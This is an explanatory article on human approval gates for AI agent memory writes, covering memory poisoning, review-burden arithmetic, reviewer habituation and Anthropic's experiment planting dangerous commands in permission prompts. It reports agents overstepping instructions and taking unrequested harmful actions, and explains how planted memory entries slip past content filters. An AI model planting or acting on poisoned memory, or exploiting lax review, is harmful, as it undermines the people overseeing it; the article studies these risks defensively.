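# Human approval of AI agent memory writes and the burden of review

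## What does it mean to approve an AI agent's memory, and how does an approval gate work?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions as well as generating text. The model outputs a request for an action, such as opening a file, running a command or sending a message. The surrounding software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model chooses the next one. The model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a new session starts with a fresh window. Many agents therefore keep a persistent memory, which is information they store in one session and can use in later ones.

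An entry is a single item stored in an agent's memory. It may hold a fact, preference, procedure or instruction, and is often no longer than a sentence. A memory write adds, changes, merges or deletes entries. Many agents write to memory on their own, but some systems have an approval gate, a rule that keeps a proposed write from taking effect until a person accepts it.

Suppose a software team's agent proposes to store the entry "The user has approved deployments without tests". A deployment puts a new version of a program into service, and tests are the automatic checks that teams usually run first. If the entry is stored, the agent will have a reason to skip those checks before future deployments.

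### How a stored sentence reaches a later session

Storing an entry does not retrain the model. Software copies the entry's text back into the context window, a step that engineers call retrieval, and the model reads it there along with everything else. One contributor to the IETF, the body that publishes internet standards, has proposed a definition on these lines: memory is the lasting record, and the context window is only a temporary projection of it. (The proposal is one person's draft and not a standard.)

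When a memory store is small, the software can load all of it. Nous Research's *Persistent Memory*, the documentation for an agent called Hermes, describes two short text files, one for the agent's own notes and one for a profile of the user. The notes file holds at most 2,200 characters, typically 8 to 15 entries, and the profile holds at most 1,375, typically 5 to 10 entries. At the start of each session, the software copies both files into the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the conversation, and doesn't update that copy until the next session. An entry that Hermes saves during a session therefore has no effect on the rest of that session but appears in every later one. Claude Code, a coding agent, loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the model's own notes, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. Larger stores need a search, in which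 the software loads only the entries that best match the current request, so the deployment entry could go unused for months until someone asks for a release.

Once loaded, the entry is still only text. Anthropic tells users that Claude treats remembered material as context, not enforced configuration, and that anyone who wants to block an action regardless of what the model decides should use a different mechanism. So the deployment entry makes the model more likely to skip the tests, or to skip the question it would otherwise have asked, but it does not turn the tests off.

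Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, puts the arrangement into two equations:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t,\ R(M_t, x_t),\ g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t,\ x_t,\ a_t,\ o_t,\ r_t)$$

In the first equation, the model $\pi_\theta$ picks an action $a_t$ based on the current input $x_t$, what the retrieval step $R$ returns from the memory $M_t$, and its goals $g_t$. In the second equation, an update step $U$ produces the next memory state $M_{t+1}$ from the old memory, the input, the action, the feedback $o_t$ from the environment and any reward signal $r_t$. An approval gate acts on the second equation by keeping $M_{t+1}$ equal to $M_t$ until a person accepts the update.

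Memory appears in both lines, from which Du concludes that one bad write can pollute the store for many steps. Suppose the agent reads the deployment entry and releases a version without testing it. Nothing breaks and nobody complains. The agent now has a reason to store a second entry, that untested releases work well for this team. This entry would seem to support the first, but it came from acting on the first.

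Switching memory off would avoid all this but make the agent less useful. Du describes a debugging assistant that, without memory, retries on Monday the fix that crashed the build on Friday. Du also cites a benchmark of linked tasks spread over several sessions, where completion fell from over 80% to roughly 45% when an agent that actively manages its memory was replaced with one that relies on a long context window. An approval gate is meant to keep the benefits of memory while blocking bad entries.

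### Why a user might want to approve entries

The deployment entry could get into memory by several routes, and only one of them involves an attacker.

The agent may have guessed, perhaps because it once released something untested and took the user's silence for consent. Nous Research offers its gate as a solution for users who find that "the agent saved a wrong assumption about me". Hermes is prone to this because after a turn it runs a background review, in which the model rereads the conversation and may save things nobody asked it to save.

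Alternatively, the user may have said yes just once, late on a Friday, to correct a spelling mistake on the home page. Memory systems are designed to generalise. In Du's example, an agent that has seen the user correct a date format three times records "user prefers DD/MM/YYYY", which is probably right. The same process turns permission given in one emergency into general permission. Du calls the current methods for this step fragile and hard to validate.

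The entry may also have been true when the agent wrote it in the spring, before the product had customers. According to Du, stale recall can be worse than none. Some software tries to update such entries automatically. Vaughan (2026), in *Dreaming V3 and the Codex CLI Memory Stack*, describes a system that changes "going to Singapore in July" to "went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. The software can use the date in that entry, but the deployment entry doesn't indicate when it will stop being true.

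Deletions and edits can do the same damage as additions. If the store contains "Run the tests before every deployment", removing that line has much the same effect as adding an instruction to skip them. Nous Research withdrew a Hermes action that replaced a whole entry because models used it to change a single phrase and wiped out the other facts in the entry.

The last route is planted text. An outsider puts a false fact or an instruction in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and the agent stores it. Security specialists call this memory poisoning. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia contrasts it with ordinary prompt injection, which tricks an assistant during a conversation and typically loses its effect when the conversation ends. A planted entry may affect the agent weeks later, in a conversation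 the attacker has no part in. Kasabji adds that most of the people demonstrating the technique so far are security researchers. He recommends that every remembered item be stored with its provenance, meaning where and when it came from, and that low-trust items be reviewed and expire.

Automatic filters catch some of this. Hermes scans each entry for known attack patterns and invisible characters before accepting it, but the deployment sentence contains neither and reads like an ordinary note. In *memorywire*, Munirathinam (2026) tested seven procedures for cleaning a store that held 30 planted entries. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how much of the planted material a procedure removes, how much useful memory survives and whether the planted material comes back. Detectors that inspect content scored 0.036, hardly better than doing nothing, while deleting by untrusted source scored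 0.64, the best result. Munirathinam wrote both the software and the benchmark, and the test covered cleanup rather than screening new writes, so it supports the case for a gate only by analogy. No automatic procedure could remove an instruction inside an otherwise legitimate entry from a trusted source without also destroying good memory. The software sets those entries aside for a person, but Munirathinam did not test whether the person does better with them.

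### A write's path through the gate

memorywire is a proposed common format for memory operations, with working software to go with it, so that an agent could store and recall entries in the same way whichever database lies underneath. Its approval procedure is called diff-and-approve. A diff displays what a change would add and remove; programmers use diffs to review each other's code, and Munirathinam borrows the practice openly.

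The agent first sends a `remember` request with its own identifier, the text of the entry and a type (here "semantic", the label for facts). It can add a source, an expiry date, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a flag named `approval_required`. The write goes to review if the operator has connected the approval component and either the flag is true or the request matches a rule the operator has set.

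Next the software compares the proposal with what the store already holds. A reviewer who sees the deployment entry beside "Run the tests before every deployment" will ask questions that the entry alone would not prompt. A diff clearly shows a change to one existing entry, but it is harder for software to match two separately worded entries that contradict each other.

While it awaits review, the proposal is a staged write, which cannot yet influence the agent. In memorywire, each database row has a column for its deletion time, which is empty for live entries. A staged write gets the value −1 there, and every recall query returns only rows where the column is empty. Recall therefore skips the proposal as if it were already deleted, but the proposal is still in the same table as live memory, where the reviewer's screen can compare the two. Munirathinam ran 16 test scenarios, one of them on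 pending approval, against five storage systems. No scenario failed, although 12 of the 80 combinations did not run because of known limits in the storage systems.

The reviewer then receives a request and returns a response. The right-hand column below fills in the fields with invented values.

| Message | Field | What it holds | The deployment entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | `operation` | `remember`, `forget` or `merge` | `remember` |
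| Request | `agent_id` | which agent is asking | release-helper |
| Request | original request | the agent's full call | the sentence, type "semantic", no source |
| Request | diff | change against the current store | one entry added, none altered |
| Request | reasoning (optional) | the stated grounds for the write | "User skipped tests on Friday" |
| Response | `approved` | true or false | false |
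| Response | `reviewer` | who decided | the team lead |
| Response | `reviewed_at` | when, in milliseconds since the start of 1970 | Monday, 09:14 |
| Response | `reason` (optional) | the reviewer's grounds | "One emergency, no general rule" |

Approval clears the −1 and makes the entry live. Rejection deletes it. The reviewer can also reconcile the entry by merging its text into an existing entry or deleting an older one that it supersedes. If the operator opts in, the reference interface can learn to accept recurring patterns without review. Every decision goes into an audit log with the reviewer's identity. The program only appends to that log, but Munirathinam acknowledges that anyone who can write to the database file can change existing lines.

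The source field is optional and confidence defaults to 1.0, so an agent that fills in neither creates an entry with no recorded source and full confidence. The approval procedure covers `remember`, `forget` and `merge` but by default leaves out `expire`, which removes entries by age or similar rules. An expiry rule could therefore delete the instruction to run tests without anyone's approval.

Other designs hold the request instead of the row. The gate that the developer alphaonedev documents stores the agent's full request in a table of pending actions and immediately returns a pending status to the caller. When an approver agrees, the software runs the original request as if it had just arrived and records the time and the approver's name. *vouch*, a small project in alpha, keeps proposals as files in a folder and uses the version-control system Git as its log. Both let either a person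 or an agent approve, so "approved" in such a log does not by itself mean that a person read the entry.

Hermes lets people review memory writes before storage, so Munirathinam's claim that no memory framework ships this feature is too strong as a statement about agents in general. It may hold for the memory libraries that the paper surveys.

### Hermes Agent's `write_approval`

Hermes controls its approval gate with a single setting, `write_approval`. When it is true, every save needs the user's approval, and the form of the request depends on where the write comes from. If the agent wants to save something during a conversation in the interactive command line, Hermes asks inline and shows the full text of the entry. Nous Research justifies this on the grounds that entries are small enough to read in full. Inline prompts aren't available for writes from a messaging app, a script or the background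 review, so Hermes stages those writes. The user types `/memory pending` to list them, with a tag marking those from the background review, and then approves or rejects them by number, or uses `all` to approve or reject the whole list.

Hermes has a similar approval gate for skills, which are longer files that hold procedures. These files are too large to read in a chat window, so the user sees a one-line gist and has to open the full diff separately. A user can therefore approve the text after reading only the gist.

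The memory store may change between the staging of a write and the user's decision. Suppose Hermes holds the entry "Releases go out from the main branch; run the tests first", and the background review stages a patch that would change the second half to "the user has approved deployments without tests". Before the user looks at the list of pending writes, another session edits the entry to add that paying customers now depend on the product. If Hermes simply applied the patch on approval, it would change a different text from the one the user had agreed to change. Hermes prevents this by recording the full entry that a staged patch or removal targets and showing it in the list. If the entry has since changed, approval fails and the write stays pending until the user rejects it. Hermes also refuses older staged changes that lack this record.

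This protection applies to patches and removals. New entries have no existing text to compare against, and Nous Research describes no equivalent check for them. If a user approved the deployment sentence three weeks after the agent proposed it, it would be added to memory even if the facts behind it had changed.

Waiting for approval disrupts an agent less here than it does with most permission requests. When an agent asks to run a command, its next step usually depends on the answer. A new Hermes memory entry would not load before the next session anyway, so the agent can carry on and the person can decide later. The delay causes problems for users who forget that the list of pending writes exists. Nous Research's troubleshooting advice for users who told Hermes to remember something, only to find it forgotten in the next session, lists a write still awaiting approval as a possible cause.

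### Defaults in 2026

Few users will encounter these gates unless they look for them. In memorywire, `approval_required` is false unless the caller or a policy rule asks for review. In Hermes, memory is on and `write_approval` is off by default. Even then, the background review stages its patches and removals, but new entries go straight into memory. After the background review updates the memory, the user by default sees a short notice in the chat that doesn't include the content. A verbose setting adds a preview, and another setting removes the notice while the writes continue.

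As of June 2026, OpenAI's *Memories* describes the memory feature in Codex, its coding agent, as off by default and unavailable at launch in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. Once a user turns it on, Codex generates memories in the background from earlier threads that have been idle long enough, six hours by default according to Vaughan's *Codex Built-In Memory Deep Dive* (2026). Vaughan describes a two-phase process, and OpenAI's settings let users choose one model to extract material from each thread and another to consolidate it. Codex skips short sessions and redacts secrets.

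OpenAI describes no step at which Codex users approve individual memory entries. Users consent to the feature as a whole or to one thread at a time, through a command that controls whether the current thread may use existing memories and whether Codex may draw new ones from it. Another setting excludes any thread that used web search or other external sources, which screens by origin without a reviewer. OpenAI advises people to read the memory files before sharing them, but by then the entries may have been influencing sessions for weeks.

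Claude Code's automatic notes are on by default, according to two unofficial guides. Claude Almanac's *Auto Memory (MEMORY.md)* dates the feature to 26 February 2026, and *Claude Code Memory* explains how to switch it off. Claude Code does ask for approval the first time a project's instruction files import a file from outside the working directory. It lists the files and waits for an answer, because other people may have committed them to the project. The user makes one decision about a source, whereas a memory gate would require a decision about every sentence.

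### Approval rate, catch rate and review burden

The easiest figure to take from an approval gate's log is the approval rate, the share of all requests that reviewers accept. The figure that matters for safety is the catch rate, the share of harmful items shown to a reviewer that the reviewer rejects. The two are easy to confuse. The four invented reviewers below each saw 1,000 proposed writes and approved 970.

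| Harmful writes among the 1,000 | Harmful writes rejected | Harmless writes rejected | Approval rate | Catch rate | Harmful writes stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 97% | 100% | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 25 | 97% | 50% | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 30 | 97% | 0% | 10 |
| 100 | 30 | 0 | 97% | 30% | 70 |

The first and third reviewers have the same approval rate, even though the first caught every harmful entry and the third caught none. The fourth approved every harmless entry but also approved 70 harmful ones.

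A little algebra gives the general case. Write $h$ for the share of proposed writes that are harmful, $c$ for the catch rate and $f$ for the share of harmless writes that the reviewer rejects. The approval rate is then

$$A = 1 - hc - (1-h)f$$

With $A = 0.97$, this is one equation with three unknowns. Since $f$ cannot be negative, the catch rate $c$ can be at most $0.03/h$, which restricts it only when more than 3% of the writes are harmful. If 10% are harmful, a reviewer who approves 97% of all writes catches at most 30% of the harmful ones, as in the last row. Unless almost every proposed write is harmful, a 97% approval rate is also consistent with a catch rate of zero. A high approval rate can therefore show that a reviewer is poor when harmful writes are common, but it cannot show that a reviewer is good.

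Review burden is the number or share of writes that a system sends to a person, or the time that person spends reviewing them. In the table, each of the four reviewers has the same burden of 1,000 writes. The burden depends heavily on settings. For example, Hermes sends the user every write when its gate is on, but only the background patches and removals when it is off.

Gate software can easily record burden and approval rate. It cannot record the catch rate, because a memorywire response contains the decision, the reviewer, the time and perhaps a reason, but not whether the entry was harmful. Munirathinam plans a study with 10 to 20 outside operators and a standard questionnaire on mental workload, but had not run it when the paper appeared. The study's main measure is whether median review time is lower with diff-and-approve than with blind approval of every entry. That is a strange standard,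 since blind approval takes almost no time and catches nothing. To measure the catch rate as well, the experimenters would have to add entries to the queue that they already knew were harmful.

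## How many entries would a person have to review?

Review burden depends first on how much the agents write. If a gate sends every write to a person, the daily number is

$$W = N \times s \times m$$

where $N$ is the number of agents, $s$ is the number of sessions each agent runs per day and $m$ is the number of memory writes per session. A reviewer who spends $d$ seconds on each decision needs $T = W \times d$ seconds a day.

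If an agent makes 20 writes a day and a reviewer spends 20 seconds on each, the review takes just under 7 minutes a day. Fifty such agents make 1,000 writes a day, which take about 5.6 hours to review at the same pace. At 2 minutes per write, enough time to look at some supporting evidence, the same 1,000 writes take about 33 hours, slightly more than four people could review in eight hours without a break.

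The 20 writes and both review times are assumptions, and the answer is very sensitive to them:

| Agents | Writes per agent per day (assumed) | Writes per day | Time at 20 seconds each | Time at 2 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 7 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 33 minutes | 3.3 hours |
| 50 | 5 | 250 | 1.4 hours | 8.3 hours |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 5.6 hours | 33 hours |
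| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 28 hours | 167 hours |

The same formula gives how many agents one person can supervise. Someone with 15 minutes a day can make 45 decisions at 20 seconds each, which is enough for a little over two agents. At 2 minutes each, the same person can make 7 decisions, which is enough for about a third of one agent.

### Is 20 writes a day realistic?

No one seems to have published a count of how many entries a working agent writes per day. Each available measurement covers only part of the formula.

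*Memory as Infrastructure* (2026) describes eight months of work on a single codebase of 633,446 lines, with software that captures and sorts new memories at the end of each session. In the final two months, the only period with a count, the project had 90 session boundaries, or about 1.5 a day. At that rate, an agent would have to make about 13 writes per session to reach 20 a day. If it made 3 per session, a person could read the day's writes in a minute and a half.

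Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours per week with the tool. Spread over five days, that is 4 hours a day, so 20 writes a day would mean one every 12 minutes. That rate is plausible for an agent like Hermes, which saves preferences, corrections and completed work without being asked, but it is a guess.

Benchmarks tend to assume much more writing. The test workload in *AMV-L* (2026), a paper on keeping large memory stores fast, has 50,000 memory writes and 10,000 requests for the model to answer something, or five writes per request. The workload is synthetic and meant to strain the store. Du uses an imaginary agent with 50 user interactions a day to illustrate a different point. At five writes per interaction, that agent would make 250 writes a day, which would take 83 minutes to review at 20 seconds each. Neither the ratio nor the number of interactions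 is a measurement, but 20 entries a day could be far too low for a busy agent as well as too high for a quiet one.

The number of entries also depends on what counts as a write. In *MemForest* (2026), one write covers a whole session. By that definition, the codebase project would make only 1.5 writes a day, although each could contain dozens of statements to check. Sessions are just as hard to compare. Nous Research explains that Hermes starts a new session each time someone launches it from the command line, but that a chat in a messaging app can run for weeks as a single session. For such a chat, an operator would do better to count writes per day directly.

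### How long does one decision take?

The limits of the Hermes notes file imply an average entry of roughly 150 to 275 characters. A person can read that in 20 seconds with a little time left to think. But Nous Research advises putting several related facts in each entry. One of its example entries lists the user's operating system, package manager, two container programs, shell and code editor. A reviewer who knows the machine can confirm all of this at a glance, but anyone else has to look it up.

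Checking an entry against the conversation behind it takes longer. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) examined 400 unedited memory writes from two collections of long conversations. Language models judged whether the earlier conversation supported each entry, first seeing only the passages the writing model had cited, then up to 12 more from the earlier history, for at most 16 in total. Nearly 60% of the entries that looked unsupported on their citations alone turned out to have support elsewhere.

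A human reviewer who trusted the citations would therefore probably reject many valid entries. But reading 16 passages in 2 minutes leaves 7.5 seconds for each. Liu and Zhao did not time any people, but their procedure suggests that 2 minutes is enough for only a partial check and that a full one could take several times as long.

Between 17% and 21% of the entries still lacked support after the wider search, though an unsupported entry is not necessarily harmful. If the fifty agents in the example had a similar rate, a reviewer would have to reject or correct about 200 of their 1,000 daily writes. Correcting an entry takes more time than approving it, so the average time per decision would rise further.

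### What adds to the volume

The number of writes grows in proportion to the number of parallel agents, and each decision may also take longer. Nous Research tells users not to point two agents at the same memory, because each would build on the other's entries, and suggests a separate profile for each agent. A person who reviews fifty agents would then have to compare proposals against fifty different stores. If ten agents discover that a test server has moved, the reviewer may also get ten proposals with slightly different wording.

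Longer runs give an agent more time to find things worth saving before anyone checks its work. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that in Claude Code's longest-running sessions, the time it works before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes within three months. Those sessions are extreme cases, and their length doesn't show how many entries the agent writes per hour.

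Background reviews can produce proposals after the user has stopped paying attention. Hermes lets users change how often these reviews run, so they can reduce the number of proposals they have to check. It also lets them use a cheaper model for the reviews. In Nous Research's tests, this cut the cost by a factor of roughly three to five, and the cheaper reviews captured the same memories. Proposing entries is therefore getting cheaper, but a person still needs as much time to check each one.

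A person would also have to review changes to old entries. When a new entry would overflow the Hermes store, the memory tool returns an error, and the agent has to send a batch of changes that shortens or removes old entries and adds the new one. Nous Research gives the example of merging three notes about what a project uses into one, which removes three entries and adds a fourth. A gate could present this as one decision or four, but either way the reviewer has to check that the new text keeps everything that mattered in the old. Capping the store's size may therefore limit how much a person would have to read to check the whole store, but it doesn't limit the number of writes. Du writes that, in memory systems generally, a well-designed update step also summarises, removes duplicates, resolves contradictions and deletes.

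Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its main internal platform had about 30,000 research and engineering agents running at once during August, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The figure does not separate agents that keep persistent memory from those that don't. If each agent made 20 writes a day, there would be 600,000 writes to review daily, and at 20 seconds each, that would occupy more than 400 people full time.

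At Anthropic, software screens each action before these agents carry it out. Of more than a billion decisions in August, it blocked some 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system looks at activity afterwards. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that this system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of those go to a person. Human review therefore covers a tiny share of the activity, and its value depends on how well the software selects what people see.

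### When writes arrive faster than decisions

Suppose that one person spends two hours a day reviewing the fifty agents' writes. At 20 seconds each, that person gets through 360 of the 1,000 that arrive, and the other 640 stay in the queue. If $C$ is the number of decisions the reviewer can make in a day and $W$ is larger than $C$, the backlog after $n$ days is

$$B_n = B_0 + n(W - C)$$

where $B_0$ is the backlog at the start. The backlog grows by the same amount every day and never levels off. After 30 days, 19,200 writes are waiting. If the reviewer takes them in order, a write that joins the queue on that day will wait another 53 days.

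Matching capacity to the average number of writes would not be enough, because writes don't arrive evenly. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, where arrivals and review times both vary at random, the average number of items waiting or under review is

$$L = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{W}{C} < 1$$

A reviewer who is busy half the time has an average of one item on hand. The average rises to 9 when the reviewer is busy 90% of the time, and to 99 at 99%. Agents that finish their work together overnight would produce sharper bursts than this model assumes, so a reviewer needs some spare time.

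More reviewers would raise $C$, and a rule that sends fewer writes to a person would lower $W$. An operator who does neither has three options. The first is to make the agents wait, either by pausing them or by letting them work without what they have learned. The second is to drop proposals that nobody has read after a certain time, which loses good entries along with bad ones. The third is to lower the standard of review. To clear 1,000 writes in two hours, the reviewer would have to decide each one in 7.2 seconds, and might also catch fewer bad writes as requests repeat.

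Lowering the standard is the easiest of these to do without noticing. A Hermes user can clear a month's backlog with one command that approves the whole list. This empties the queue and logs an approval for every entry, even if nobody has read them.

A large backlog can create more work for the reviewer. Suppose an agent discovers that a server needs an unusual port number and proposes an entry about it. Until someone approves the entry, the agent may have to rediscover the fact in later sessions, and it may propose it again each time. Hermes rejects exact duplicates of entries it already has, but it does not catch the same fact in different words. The longer a patch waits, the more time other sessions have to change the entry it refers to. If that entry changes, the reviewer may spend time on a patch that Hermes will refuse.

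### What happened to code review at one company

No comparable study of a memory queue appears to exist, but software companies have had a similar problem with code. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague usually reviews before it is merged into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer with the help of AI.

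The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its level, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. Over the study period, the share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

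The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, but most of the extra work still went into the product. After the mandate, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than comparable ones by the same authors in the same month. The queue for reviews with comments never returned to its earlier speed. He and colleagues conclude that reviewers did not get faster and that the company kept up by sending work around them.

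It isn't clear that this did any damage. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that such measures miss many defects, as well as problems that take longer to appear. The company was also an unusually favourable place for AI tools, with no limits on spending, and the developers chose when to start using them.

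Code review differs most from memory review in the size and number of items. The median pull request in April 2026 changed 61 lines, whereas a memory entry may be one sentence, so a person can approve or reject far more entries per hour. Code reviewers usually know the program and review it as part of their job. The owner of a personal assistant has other things to do, but knows their own preferences best. A fall in written comments is also less meaningful for memory, since an accurate one-sentence entry rarely needs a comment.

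Code also gives people more chances to find a mistake after approval. Tests fail, programs crash, and a developer can trace the fault to a change and undo it. A false memory entry may only make an agent slightly too willing to skip a step in one kind of task, months later. A steady rate of reversals is therefore less reassuring for memory than for code. Even for code, He and colleagues could not calculate a catch rate, because they could count comments and approvals but not the defects reviewers missed.

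## How does attention fall when approval requests repeat?

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the typical reviewer came to approve roughly twice as many code changes without comment. People who stop reading what they approve may do so for three different reasons. They may be habituated, meaning that they respond less and less to a kind of request that has appeared many times with nothing bad happening afterwards. They may be tired. Or they may have noticed that almost every request is harmless and decided that reading them all isn't worth the time.

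A reviewer who approves requests without reading them may be tired, may be habituated to the prompt, or may have good reasons not to read. The approval log looks the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Rest helps a tired reviewer and a redesigned prompt may help a habituated one, but neither does much for someone who has good reasons not to read. Most of the evidence comes from permission prompts in coding agents and from security warnings. No published experiment appears to have measured how often reviewers catch bad memory entries as approvals repeat, so applying these results to memory is an inference.

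### Habituation, tiredness or a reasonable decision

Habituation comes from seeing similar prompts repeatedly, so it should set in after a few of them, fade during a break, and weaken when the prompt looks different, even if the content is of the same kind. Tiredness instead builds with time and effort, so a tired reviewer should get worse at everything, including kinds of request they have never seen before, and a new colour scheme should make little difference.

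The reasonable decision needs some arithmetic. Reading a request is worthwhile if

$$h \times c \times L > k$$

where $h$ is the share of requests that are harmful, $c$ is the chance that reading a harmful request reveals the harm, $L$ is the loss that a rejection would prevent, and $k$ is the cost of reading. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful, reading takes 20 seconds, and the reader always spots the harm. The reader spends 5.6 hours for each harmful request found, so reading pays off only if the harm would take more than 5.6 hours to put right. If the reader spots half of the harmful requests, the threshold doubles to about 11 hours.

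Reviewers don't know $h$ at the start, but they can learn it. If they initially treat every value of $h$ as equally likely and then see $n$ harmless requests in a row, their estimate of the chance that the next one is harmful is $1/(n+2)$, or about 14% after 5 requests and 2% after 50. A rested and attentive person would therefore also read less as a session went on. Unlike a habituated person, they should start reading again when the stakes rise or harmful requests become more common.

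| | Habituation | Tiredness | Reasonable decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| During a session | Attention falls within a few similar prompts | Attention falls with hours worked, on other tasks too | Reading falls as harmless requests add up |
| After a night's rest | Partial recovery | Recovery | No change |
| Same request, new appearance | Recovery | Little change | Little change |
| Higher stakes | Little change unless the prompt looks different | Some recovery, with effort | More reading |

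All three can affect the same person on the same afternoon, and few studies try to separate them.

### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans. In this mode, a classifier, a second language model that judges the agent's actions, replaces most permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with an experiment on human approval.

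Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it never ran anything dangerous.

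The testers rejected the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, a catch rate of 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of them caught the command (800 times for the classifier, 6 for the testers), and the other cells follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
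| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the classifier and the testers would have caught 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that it blocked (15%).

Testers caught the dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's catch rate stayed flat. This is the most direct evidence that repetition matters for agent approvals, but it is limited because each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the drop compares different people rather than the same people over time. Anthropic doesn't report whether the vendor chose the timing of the command at random or how many testers were in each group. If people who click quickly are more likely to reach a fiftieth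 prompt than people who read, the late group would contain more careless testers from the start, which would lower its catch rate even if nobody's attention had changed.

The early figure matters at least as much as the fall. Even near the start, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Some may have brought habits from similar prompts in their normal work. They also had little reason to read the commands, because the code wasn't theirs and they would lose nothing if a command destroyed it, so for them $L$ was close to zero. A developer with a live customer database might do much better. However, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful.

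Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier rejected in the experiment. This matters because a reviewer who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real ones. But it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, compared with 11% in the experiment. Anthropic wrote at the time that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who already reviewed every action carefully.

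Anthropic paid for the study, which supports its own product change, and published it in the announcement of that change. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), commenting on the announcement in a post with the same title, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant approval requests don't lead to safe behaviour. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through, and he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resistance to planted instructions.

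Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 in which people were doing real work and which its safety monitoring had already flagged. Among the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who review by hand may be doing riskier work, because Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

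The post cites a 97% approval rate as further evidence that users click reflexively. But unless harmful requests are common, users could approve 97% of requests and still catch all of the harmful ones or none, so the planted commands are much stronger evidence. A more telling fact is that users reject a far larger share of Claude's plans than of its permission requests, a difference that general tiredness wouldn't explain.

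### What reviewers do at work

Developers' own accounts mostly describe a reasonable decision to match their attention to the stakes, as the arithmetic predicts. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and only 47.7% believed that they read requests carefully. However, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely than others, and 63.6% look harder at unexpected ones. Many are also more careful at work than on personal projects.

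People can give a dangerous request extra attention only if they notice the danger. In the same survey, 31.8% said they check the file that the request names, and 25.2% said they concentrate on the command or the title. These shortcuts work when the danger is in the part they look at. In Anthropic's experiment, a dangerous command appeared in an ordinary prompt, so only the text could give a tester reason to look closer. Survey respondents probably also overstate how careful they are, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that more than a third have become less careful.

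The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI systems, also adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the system. But some described losing attention without noticing at the time, which is hard to call a decision. A person may choose to skim at first and then lose the ability to tell when skimming is no longer safe.

Users may also shift their attention from approval prompts to the agent's work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than beginners, but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have found the prompts a nuisance while they watched the work itself. If so, a drop in the share of bad requests caught at the prompt would overstate how much oversight such users had given up.

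Code review provides longer records of the same people. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews of pull requests written by AI agents, made over about seven months by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten. From the early half of each person's reviews to the late half, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews that requested changes halved. When reviews were ordered by the reviewer's experience, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last, while line-by-line comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

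In the same projects, the approval rate for code written by people fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, while the rate for agents' code rose, so general leniency doesn't seem to explain the rise. The size of the agents' changes doesn't seem to explain it either, because it hardly moved. A growing workload fits a trend over months better than tiredness within a session does. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because requests waited longer in the queue.

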